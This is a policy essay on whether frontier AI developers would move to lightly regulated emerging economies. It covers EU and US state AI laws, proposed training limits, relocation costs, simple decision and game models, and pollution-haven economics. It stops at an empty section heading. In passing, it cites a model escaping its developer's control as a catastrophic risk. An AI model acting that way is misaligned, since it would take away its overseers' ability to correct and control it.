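# Will emerging economies become havens for lightly regulated frontier AI development?

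## What a haven for frontier AI would be, and which rules it would offer escape from

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity because its rules on it are weaker than those elsewhere. Tax havens are a familiar example. In artificial intelligence (AI), the worry is about havens for building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The European Union and three American states have passed laws regulating developers of these models. Some governments elsewhere hope to attract the same developers by promising light regulation.

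Whether developers would move to havens matters to any government weighing a strict law. If a developer responds by moving its work to a country without such a law, the first government loses its oversight, along with the jobs and taxes, and its people remain exposed to the risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model might contribute by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Harms of this kind easily cross borders, so moving the work abroad would not protect people at home. But if developers would stay, their threats to leave are a poor reason to weaken a law.

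A country must meet three conditions to count as a haven: its rules on the activity are weaker than those of the home state (the country where the developer is now based), the activity arrives, and it arrives because of the weaker rules.

A country does not become a haven just because an American company builds a data centre there for the cheap electricity. If its AI rules are as strict as those in America, they offer no escape and did not attract the company. Even a country with no AI law would not be a haven if the company would have come anyway for the power. The useful test is whether the project would have gone elsewhere had the rules been equal. That is hard to establish, because a company announcing an investment will usually praise the land, power, tax treatment and friendly government together. A country also fails to become a haven if its government advertises very light rules but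 no developer responds.

### The four activities that could move

"AI development" covers several kinds of work, and a company can put each in a different country.

Training is the computation that produces a model, together with the research around it. The few companies that train frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which run most of their work from the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which run most of theirs from China. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, usually happens alongside training because developers use their models to help build the next ones.

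Hosting compute means owning or operating the data centres where models are trained and run, including their specialised chips and power supply. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle host much of this compute and rent capacity to developers. Staff in San Francisco can direct a training run in another country, so a developer can move its training abroad without relocating its researchers.

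Incorporation is the choice of a company's legal home, which a company can change without moving its chips or researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in California. Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, although its managers and engineers work mainly in China.

Selling or running AI systems means offering a finished model to customers. The leading American developers do this over the internet in most of the world, including many countries where they don't train models or own data centres.

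A country might become a haven for one of these activities but not the others. The safety risk depends mostly on training, internal deployment and release, but much of what governments announce is hosting.

### Which countries count as emerging economies

The term "emerging economy" has no official definition. The nearest convenient equivalent is the World Bank's middle-income group, which the Bank redraws each July according to gross national income per person. Until the end of June 2027, lower-middle-income countries are those with between $1,176 and $4,635 per person, and upper-middle-income countries are those with between $4,636 and $14,375, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Argentina, El Salvador, India and Vietnam are all middle-income countries. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that Vietnam and the Philippines moved from the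 lower-middle to the upper-middle group in July 2026.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which commentators often name as possible havens, are exceptions in this discussion. The International Monetary Fund still counts both among emerging and developing economies, but the World Bank classes them as high-income countries, well above the $14,375 line. A Gulf state can also pay for data centres out of oil and gas wealth, so its success in attracting them would be weak evidence about the chances of a poorer country that had only light regulation to offer.

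China is hard to classify for a different reason. It is still a middle-income country, but it already has frontier developers and a good deal of AI law. UDLAP's *Mapped*, a page from a Mexican university, lists it in the upper-middle group with Brazil and Mexico, and it was not among the six countries that the World Bank moved up in July 2026. Its income is close to the group's ceiling, which the World Bank adjusts and had set at $13,935 a year earlier. China's 2023 measures on generative AI make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content, and many of those companies must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. China therefore regulates the release of AI strictly, but its training much less so. For this question, it is better to treat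 China as a home state, whose developers might someday want to leave, than as a likely host state for American ones.

### The rules now on the books

The EU's AI Act and the three American laws all use the amount of computation in training, measured in arithmetic operations, to decide which models need the most attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the total includes later fine-tuning. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figure. In all three states, the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates'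 revenue.

| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From January 2027 |
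| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration from January 2027, safety framework and audits from January 2028 |

The duties mostly concern testing, documentation and disclosure. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold must also test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft.

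In California a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds. With each new release it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. State law also bans retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger.

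New York keeps most of this and also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but registration doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe.

Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor each year. The developer must have no financial interest in the auditor, and must give it the unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, dates the duty from January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. California has begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California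 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws from September 2026, one of which bars unregistered auditors from doing AI audits from January 2029. A software trade association opposed both laws as a source of fragmentation, while OpenAI supported them.

These laws have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared American state bills with rules abroad and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. As more countries adopt these measures, fewer are left that could offer developers looser rules.

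Fines alone would not justify a developer's move out of the American states. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records that an amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. EU fines could reach $300 million for the same company, and the European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. The burden of compliance has to be assessed separately, on other evidence.

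None of the four laws requires official approval of a training run on safety grounds, puts its main duties on data centre owners, or depends on where a company is incorporated. A country that offers to host compute under light AI rules is therefore offering relief from duties that those owners do not have. Small developers would also gain little by moving, since the heavier American duties do not apply to those with less than $500 million in revenue. A large developer could avoid public disclosure, incident reports and outside audits, but only if the laws did not also cover foreign models sold to customers in their jurisdictions.

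### The stronger rules under discussion

The calculation could change if legislators adopt US proposals now circulating. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called for a federal law with mandatory independent testing. According to Quartz (2026), the law would cover models above 10²⁵ operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes giving officials the authority to stop or discourage a developer from releasing to customers any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

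By November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have power over training as well. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gave an early outline of a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

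Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but the outline would add to existing law. Under it, a federal law would be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). States could go further in most areas, and companies would still be liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness.

Today's duties apply largely to reports and releases. A government veto over training, or a compulsory wait before internal use, would apply to work inside the laboratory. This difference matters for havens because a company determined to avoid such rules would have to move the research itself.

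It would also have more reason to try. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a forecast by the AI Futures Project of the effects of a 60 to 90 day wait on every model improvement, starting in January 2027. In the median result, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The uncertainty is wide, and the group considers the wait too short. But a company that believes it is in a close race may consider avoiding a two-month delay worth far more than a $1 million fine.

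Anthropic has begun to accept such limits voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports its decision to postpone a training run, a delay that Lifland puts at six weeks. The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei's outline is not yet a bill, but a compulsory wait would burden a rival that had not chosen such limits more than it would burden Anthropic.

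## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

A government veto over training, or a compulsory wait between models, would give a frontier developer a serious reason to leave. Some observers expect havens to form as a result, as they did for money and shipping. Others expect frontier developers to stay, because their chips, staff, customers and home governments make it hard to leave. A middle view is that only parts of the industry will move, such as data centres, small developers or businesses run largely by AI. Governments would then compete for those parts with tax breaks and electricity more than with weak safety rules.

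### The case that havens will form

In *Offshore*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023), a former intelligence analyst for New York State, expects AI companies to build chains of offshore entities like those used in money laundering once governments regulate them effectively. An oligarch, for example, can own a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami through a trust in Liechtenstein, a shell company in Jersey and more shell companies in the Cayman Islands. Investigators then have to follow the chain through each place.

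The essay describes a hypothetical firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with misinformation from a model that has no safeguards. The law in the firm's home country may forbid this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and rents a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

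A finished model does resemble money in that it can cross a border in moments and is hard to trace or seize. Nussbaum adds the example of merchant ships, which owners register in Panama and Liberia under "flags of convenience" to avoid stricter safety, tax and labour rules. Few of these ships operate from the countries whose flags they fly, but those countries still benefit. Nussbaum argues that if owners can avoid rules with objects as large and easy to track as ships, governments will find software even harder to control.

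Shipping is a weaker precedent than it looks. Maritime law gives the country of registration the main responsibility for a ship's safety, so an owner can change which rules apply by registering the ship elsewhere. But an AI developer that re-registered abroad would keep its duties under present AI laws. Nussbaum also concedes that the most effective AI systems tend to belong to large firms with much to lose from irresponsible behaviour, but expects models to become smaller and cheaper and to reach organisations with less to lose. If so, havens for misusing AI would appear well before havens for training frontier models.

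In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, applies the idea to developers. He compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome "might move development to jurisdictions with fewer regulatory restrictions". Avoiding safety rules would then give a developer a competitive advantage, because it would save the time and money its rivals must spend on demanding tests. Marwala bases this argument on incentives and names no developer that has moved for this reason.

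Marwala proposes that governments recognise one another's core safety standards and require developers to have a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained and tested a model, before they can sell it. A developer that moved abroad would still need the passport to reach its customers, so it would have less reason to move.

Danny Tobey, who leads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, made a similar argument in an article for the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that promotes investment. He compared heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which makes it swell somewhere else.

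Stricter rules strengthen this case. Under a compulsory wait, a developer outside the rule could use each new model to build the next while its rivals waited. A longer wait would make that freedom more valuable. The policy might fail even if most developers stayed where they are, because one capable company could leave and the others could then demand relief to keep up.

### What OpenAI actually warned of

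In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that attacks the case for deregulating AI, Abiri (2025) presents OpenAI as believing that havens will emerge. According to Abiri, the company warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. Abiri cites OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which was then preparing its AI Action Plan.

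In its submission, OpenAI (2025) listed among China's strategic advantages the country's ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage created by American states that pass their own AI laws. OpenAI argued that these laws are easier to enforce against American developers than against Chinese ones. In this account, no developer relocates, but the laws burden only the American ones. OpenAI counted at least 781 state AI bills that year. It asked the federal government to shield companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal authorities from state rules on frontier model security.

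The two worries call for different responses. A government worried that developers will leave can try to stop them, or can apply its rules to every model sold in its territory. A government worried that its developers face heavier rules than their foreign rivals has to loosen those rules or impose similar ones on the rivals. OpenAI's complaint would be strongest if American developers could not leave, because they would then have no way to escape the heavier rules.

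*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a newer version of this argument. It argues that digital rules in Europe, and similar ones proposed or enacted in countries including Brazil, India and Turkey, push American firms to divert engineers and capital into compliance, while China's state-backed competitors face no comparable burden at home. The claim about China is overstated for products offered to the Chinese public. As Abiri notes, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment.

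OpenAI did make an argument about relocation, but to the British government and about copyright. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company wrote that developers decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that expensive compliance requirements would give them an incentive to train elsewhere. It wanted Britain to let developers train on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without a licence. It said that American copyright law, with its exception for fair use, had made its $500 billion Stargate data centre project in the United States possible.

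This is evidence that developers weigh legal rules when they choose a site, though it comes from a company that was lobbying for a particular rule. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would leave its home state, because OpenAI had only a small research staff in Britain, and declining to expand there would have been a much smaller loss than leaving California. The same submission names energy prices and planning rules for data centres alongside the law. OpenAI also opposed any attempt to apply British copyright law to models trained abroad, since it could not then avoid that law by training elsewhere.

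Abiri disputes the premise that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and argues that predictable rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, that cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

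These examples suggest that a developer would gain little by escaping well-designed testing and reporting duties. They do not apply to rules that impose a waiting period or prohibit a training run. Such rules are meant to delay development, so better administration would not remove the delay.

### The case that frontier developers will stay

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a company that wants to escape American authority altogether, perhaps because of restrictive federal regulation. The company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its trained models. It could not rely on computing rented abroad from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because the American government would still have power over those firms.

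The company could hardly leave in secret either. Chip smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to coordinate their departure, and journalists would notice. Redwood Research compares the likely reaction to the one that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin would face if it announced a move to Canada. It expects the president to use existing powers over exports and financial transactions to stop the AI company, with support from Congress and the public.

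A desperate company might abandon its American assets and start again. It would need a new supply of chips, but the leading manufacturers depend on American equipment and software. It would also need a bank that doesn't want to do business in the United States, which rules out nearly every major one. Its researchers' knowledge alone would probably not be enough to compete with the developers that stayed. Redwood Research concludes that a threat to relocate should carry little weight in negotiations over regulation.

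The host countries' shortage of computing power supports the same conclusion. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most nations lack the chips to train advanced models, and neither regulatory reform nor a national AI strategy can make up for that alone. The paper sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. It focuses on countries that want to build their own models, and a foreign developer could in principle bring its own chips. But getting training chips is the hardest part, and a Compute South country that offers only light rules leaves that to the developer.

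All this applies best to a sudden departure from the whole United States. A move from California to Texas would need no export licence, and Washington would have little reason to object. PYMNTS, a trade news site, reported that Texas has courted AI companies with promises of fewer restrictions. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not leave California, at a time when it needed the state's attorney general not to oppose its restructuring. Staying evidently had some value as a concession, even if a move abroad was never likely.

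A developer that wants lighter rules than California's can consider 49 other states before it looks overseas. Until Congress passes a strict federal law, the United States may be the strongest competitor to any emerging economy that wants to become a haven.

Redwood Research also considers a slower route, in which a company shifts staff and data centres abroad over several years, and expects the government to resist that too. It acknowledges that the current administration has been more lenient about chip exports, but explains that those sales leave the chip makers' profits and jobs in America. This argument is less secure, because a developer that put new data centres abroad but kept its headquarters and researchers at home could also claim to be keeping profits and jobs in America.

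### The case that only parts will move

There is a well-documented precedent for a company moving one step of its work and keeping the rest in place. Google made sure to scan the books for Google Books, its searchable library, in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and a court accepted that defence. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because none of it happened in Europe, although Europeans could use the finished service. *AI regulation* (2025), a law article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold on how governments and companies respond to one another's moves, likens the scanning to training and the display of snippets to deployment.

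They see the same opening in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but lawyers do not know whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have a reason to train elsewhere and sell in Europe. In both cases the United States is the convenient destination, so a poorer country would have to offer something the United States does not to attract developers.

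Lancieri and colleagues explain that a company with large physical assets in a country has difficulty evading its rules, because the government can seize those assets. A company that sells a digital product can supply it from abroad, as gambling sites do in countries that prohibit them. AI belongs in both categories. Training a frontier model takes buildings full of chips, but the finished model is a file, and a small enough model will run on modest equipment almost anywhere.

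The most likely users of a haven would therefore be small. Marwala's article notes that large multinationals can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems, while startups often cannot. Still, a legitimate startup has little regulation to escape in America, because the heavier duties there do not apply to small developers. The businesses with the most to gain are those whose product is illegal at home, such as the firm in Nussbaum's example, and perhaps companies run by AI agents, an arrangement that other countries do not legally recognise.

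Users can also turn to foreign providers even if developers don't relocate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that if governments severely restrict access to models without offering a supervised alternative, demand will shift to offshore providers and illicit suppliers. That would create a haven for selling or running AI, though the providers there might never have trained a frontier model.

The developers' own requests are a guide to what governments offer. OpenAI told Britain that its energy costs and planning rules had to be competitive. In a 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, Anthropic warned that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" without enough energy at home. A government can meet such requests without changing its safety rules, and it can give a tax break to a single project. Argentina has also advertised light regulation, but its data centres would still need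 power.

Ireland's history suggests that the two kinds of competition can happen together. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies by offering low taxes and light regulation within the EU. The companies hired local people at high salaries and increased exports, which encouraged the government to lower taxes and requirements further. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched the incentives, and other EU countries bore part of the cost. A government that attracts a data centre with cheap electricity may likewise find it awkward to regulate the company later, once it has become the country's largest investor.

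### Arbitrage, fragmentation and clubs

Lancieri and colleagues do not fit neatly into any of the three camps, because their model lets the home government respond when companies evade its rules. The government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade regulation by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law beyond its borders.

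A dispute over Microsoft's servers shows how this works. An American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in data centres in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Lancieri and colleagues judge, from cases rather than a count, that evasion is "relatively rare" even among firms with digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond this way.

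If every government extended its laws beyond its borders, a company would face many overlapping laws, some of them in conflict. It would have to pay to understand each one and build separate versions of its product, losing the savings from selling one product everywhere, and it might leave some markets altogether. Governments therefore face a trade-off between this fragmentation and the arbitrage they invite when their laws stop at the border.

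Groups of like-minded countries can reduce both problems by agreeing on common rules. Members keep a large shared market, and a company can't escape the rules by moving from one member to another. Lancieri and colleagues expect such groups to form from time to time within a mostly fragmented world. They doubt that a global agreement will emerge unless governments come to see AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. They also fear that companies will play governments off against each other and start a race to the bottom.

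In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold described the United States as advertising light regulation to attract AI investment. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 rescinded earlier safety measures, and they thought companies might take it as an invitation to shift operations to America. Since then, a wave of state laws and growing support among developers for a federal law have made light regulation there less certain.

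They assumed the chip shortage would ease, leaving data as the more fundamental constraint on training. If chips became plentiful, an emerging economy with permissive copyright and privacy law could be an attractive place to train. Two later sources, Redwood Research and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, still treat chips as the main obstacle.

### The developer's choice

A developer thinking of leaving has to compare the value of escaping the rules with the cost of going. In simple terms, it should move if

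S > K + T + M + pH

Here S is the saving from duties that the move actually removes. K is the cost of moving compute, T is the loss of staff who won't relocate, and M is the loss of sales. The home state blocks the move with probability p, and H is the company's loss if it does, for example through frozen accounts or an interrupted chip supply.

These figures are invented and in billions of dollars. If K is 5, T is 2 and M is 6, the move costs 13 before the home state reacts. If H is 50 and the chance of a block, p, is 0.5, then pH is 25 and the total cost rises to 38.

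| Rule at home (invented figures) | S | K + T + M | pH | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, even chance of a block | 0.1 | 13 | 25 | Stay |
| Barred training run, no chance of a block | 20 | 13 | 0 | Leave |
| Barred training run, even chance of a block | 20 | 13 | 25 | Stay |

If the company faced only reporting duties, it would stay even if its government did nothing to stop it leaving. If it were barred from a training run worth 20, it would gain 7 by leaving freely, so it would stay once the expected loss from a block exceeded 7. Since H is 50, that happens when p, the chance of being stopped, exceeds 0.14, or about one in seven.

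The formula is slightly generous to leaving, because it credits the company with the full saving even if the government stops the move. A stricter version counts the gains and moving costs only when the move succeeds, and H only when it fails:

(1 − p)(S − K − T − M) > pH

On the same figures the threshold falls from 14% to about 12%, and the decisions in the table do not change.

S and M are also connected. If the home state applies its rules to every model sold in its territory, a company that moves but keeps its customers there still has most of its duties, so S is small. Giving up those customers raises S, but it also raises M. For a company that earns most of its revenue in strict markets, moving may be unprofitable either way.

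People who expect havens think that S will grow as governments move from requiring disclosure to limiting training, and that technical progress will reduce K. People who expect developers to stay think that p and H are large enough to keep them from moving for any plausible S.

The middle view applies the calculation to each activity separately. Take a small business, again with invented figures, whose product is illegal at home. Escaping the law is worth $20 million to it. Leaving would cost it $2 million to move its computing, $1 million in lost staff and $5 million in lost sales. A 5% chance of losing another $20 million adds an expected $1 million. The total is $9 million, less than the $20 million gain, so the business leaves. The frontier developer stayed at home because it faced an even chance of a block, although escaping the law would have saved it $20 billion, a thousand times as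 much as the small business.

The third case is a new data centre, which may cost no more to build abroad than at home and needs few researchers to move with it. But its owner has few AI duties to escape, so S is close to zero, and cheap power or low tax is a more likely reason to build there than lighter AI rules.

### The host governments' choice

Whether governments would weaken their rules to attract a developer depends on what they expect in return. Suppose two countries, A and B, are competing for one developer, again with invented numbers. Attracting the developer is worth 3 to a country, or 1.5 if the two share it, and weakening the rules lowers a country's result by 1. If the rules differ, the developer goes to the country with the weaker ones. Each cell gives A's result first.

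| | B keeps its rules | B weakens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| A weakens its rules | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B keeps its rules, A gets 2 by weakening its own and 1.5 by keeping them. If B weakens its rules, A gets 0.5 by weakening its own and 0 by keeping them. Weakening is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. Both therefore weaken their rules and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 1.5 each by keeping them. This race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma.

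Now suppose the developer cannot move. The prize is zero and a country that weakens its rules loses 1, so neither country has a reason to weaken them.

For cases between those extremes, let q be the chance that the developer is able to come. Weakening the rules then raises a country's expected benefit by 1.5q, whatever the other country does, but also causes a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile only if q is above two-thirds. The government decides using its own estimate of q. If ministers overestimate it, they may weaken the rules for a developer that never arrives, and their citizens still lose the protection.

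In the middle view's version of the game, the developer can move but chooses its site for electricity. If the two countries are equally well supplied, weakening safety rules doesn't improve either one's chance of attracting the developer, and it lowers that country's expected payoff from 1.5 to 0.5. Each does better to keep its rules and build power stations, though the two might still compete by offering lower taxes.

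A club could help the two countries keep their rules, but either would gain 0.5 by breaking the agreement, and a third country outside it could take the whole prize. The game also understates the danger to people in other countries, because a government weighs the harm weak rules could do to its own people, while a catastrophe caused by an AI model could do most of its harm abroad.

### Where the three views part

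Much of this dispute turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Have companies in other industries moved to escape regulation, and were they the ones with heavy plant and large home markets, or the ones that could relocate cheaply?
- When governments compete for investment, do they weaken protective rules, or do they mostly offer tax breaks, land and power?
- Which emerging economies have offered lighter AI rules, and did any frontier developer come because of them?
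- Can enough chips and electricity reach such a country for a frontier training run, and would the United States allow it?
- Would researchers follow a developer abroad, and could the company take its money and models with it?
- Do the rules of the large markets apply to a model trained elsewhere, and do they reach a model that its developer uses only inside the company? If they miss internal use, a developer could do its riskiest work in a haven and still sell a compliant product at home.

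## Whether firms move to escape regulation: the evidence on pollution havens

Much of what economists know about companies moving to escape regulation comes from research on pollution. A pollution haven is a country that attracts polluting industry because its environmental rules are weak. The idea became a political issue in the early 1990s, when the United States, Canada and Mexico agreed to open their markets to one another through the North American Free Trade Agreement. Critics predicted that factories would move from the United States and Canada, which had strict rules, to Mexico, which did not, taking jobs and pollution with them.

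Economists have been testing that prediction ever since. Their studies cover both industries with heavy plant and industries that can move cheaply. Many include figures for the cost of the rules, so we can ask how high that cost has to be before companies respond.

### The effect and the hypothesis

Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, separated two claims that researchers had sometimes confused. The weaker claim, called the pollution haven effect, is that when a country tightens its environmental rules, it exports fewer polluting goods or imports more of them. The pollution haven hypothesis makes the much stronger prediction that when trade barriers fall, polluting industry will shift from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones.

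A pollution haven effect can exist even if the pollution haven hypothesis is false. If new rules make American steel slightly more expensive, American mills lose some orders to foreign ones, which is an example of the effect. But the United States may still be the cheapest place to make most steel, because of its capital, skilled workers and railways. Freer trade would then bring more steelmaking to the country with the strict rules. Taylor therefore treats the effect as necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis. Similarly, a strict AI law might push some training or startups abroad without turning any emerging economy into a centre of frontier development.

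Taylor breaks the pollution haven hypothesis into a chain of causes. A country's characteristics, especially its income, determine how strict its rules are, because richer people want a cleaner environment. Strict rules raise production costs, especially in polluting industries. These cost differences affect where companies produce and invest, and therefore what countries trade. Trade then changes incomes, prices and pollution in each country, and governments revise their rules in response. A poor country that grew richer by attracting factories might tighten its rules and stop being a haven.

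Any of these links can fail. Fredriksson and Mani, whose work Taylor reviews, compared 118 countries and found stricter environmental rules in open, politically stable economies. Income had no direct influence on the rules, although it strongly predicted stability. The link from rules to costs can also fail. Eskeland and Harrison (2002), in *Moving to Greener Pastures*, give the example of a steelmaker that responds to tougher limits by buying a cleaner furnace. If the furnace also uses less energy, each tonne of steel becomes cheaper to make, and the company may expand at home.

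For AI, the link between a place's income and the strictness of its rules is already weak. China is a middle-income country that regulates the release of AI strictly, while most American states are rich and have no frontier AI law. A developer looking for lax rules would not necessarily end up in a poor country.

Direct tests have found little support for the pollution haven hypothesis. Ederington, Levinson and Minier examined American manufacturing over two decades of falling tariffs. If the hypothesis were right, the United States should have made fewer dirty goods and imported more of them. American production did shift towards cleaner industries, but so did American imports. Taylor reports that the value of imports grew by 344% between 1972 and 1994, while their pollution content typically grew by less than a third as much. Tariff cuts also did not affect polluting industries more than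 others. This evidence comes from one country, and Taylor knew of no compelling test across many countries.

### How economists measure the effect

Most studies of the effect use regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other influences constant. A typical equation is

M = a(industry) + a(year) + b × E + c × T + d × F + error

Each observation is one industry in one year. M is net imports (imports minus exports) as a share of the industry's sales, and E is the industry's spending on pollution control as a share of its materials costs. T is the tariff, and F is the industry's use of capital and skilled labour. The two a terms give each industry and each year its own starting level. The coefficient of interest, b, is the percentage-point rise in M when E rises by one percentage point.

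The cost figures come from a US Census Bureau survey of what manufacturers spent on pollution control. For a long time no other country collected such data, which is why so much of this research is about American industry.

Early studies found little or no pollution-haven effect, and some even found that industries with higher pollution costs exported more. One reason is that industries differ in ways the data do not record. The invented figures below show how these differences can produce misleading results.

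| Industry (invented figures) | Pollution costs, year 1 | Net imports, year 1 | Pollution costs, year 2 | Net imports, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 3% | −10% | 4% | −8% |
| Toys | 0.5% | 30% | 0.5% | 30% |

The country is good at making chemicals, so in either year chemicals have the lower net imports despite their higher pollution costs. Comparing the industries would therefore wrongly suggest that regulation helps exports. Following chemicals from one year to the next correctly shows the opposite, since net imports rose by two points when costs rose by one. Researchers can make this comparison with panel data, which follow the same industries over several years. The industry term in the equation, known as a fixed effect, removes the influence of anything about an industry that stays the same.

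The other difficulty is that trade also affects regulation, since a government may be lenient with an industry that is already losing to imports. The industries with the most imports will then have the lowest pollution-control costs, and the regression will understate the harm that regulation does to them. Researchers deal with this by using an instrument, a factor that changes how strict the rules are but does not otherwise affect trade. A rise in pollution from neighbouring industries might work, if it leads a state to tighten its rules for all industries.

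From the late 1990s, studies using these methods began to overturn the earlier results. Taylor reports that they consistently linked higher pollution costs to fewer new plants, lower output and lower exports. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* was among the studies that revised the estimates upwards. It covered 130 industries between 1977 and 1986 and, according to the summary in Dechezleprêtre and Sato's *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014), found that a 1% increase in American pollution costs was associated with a 0.4% increase in net imports from Mexico and a 0.6% increase from Canada. The Canadian figure is hard to square with the expectation that industry seeks out the weakest rules, since Canada's rules were also strict.

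Trade figures also cannot distinguish companies that relocate from companies that lose business to foreign rivals. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies which all found that stricter American policy raises net imports, but notes that they do not consider how and where that policy changes production abroad. Imports rise when an American company moves its factory to Mexico, and they also rise when the factory closes and a Mexican rival expands. OpenAI's complaint that state laws burden American developers more than Chinese ones resembles the second case, because it does not depend on any developer moving.

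### Footloose industries

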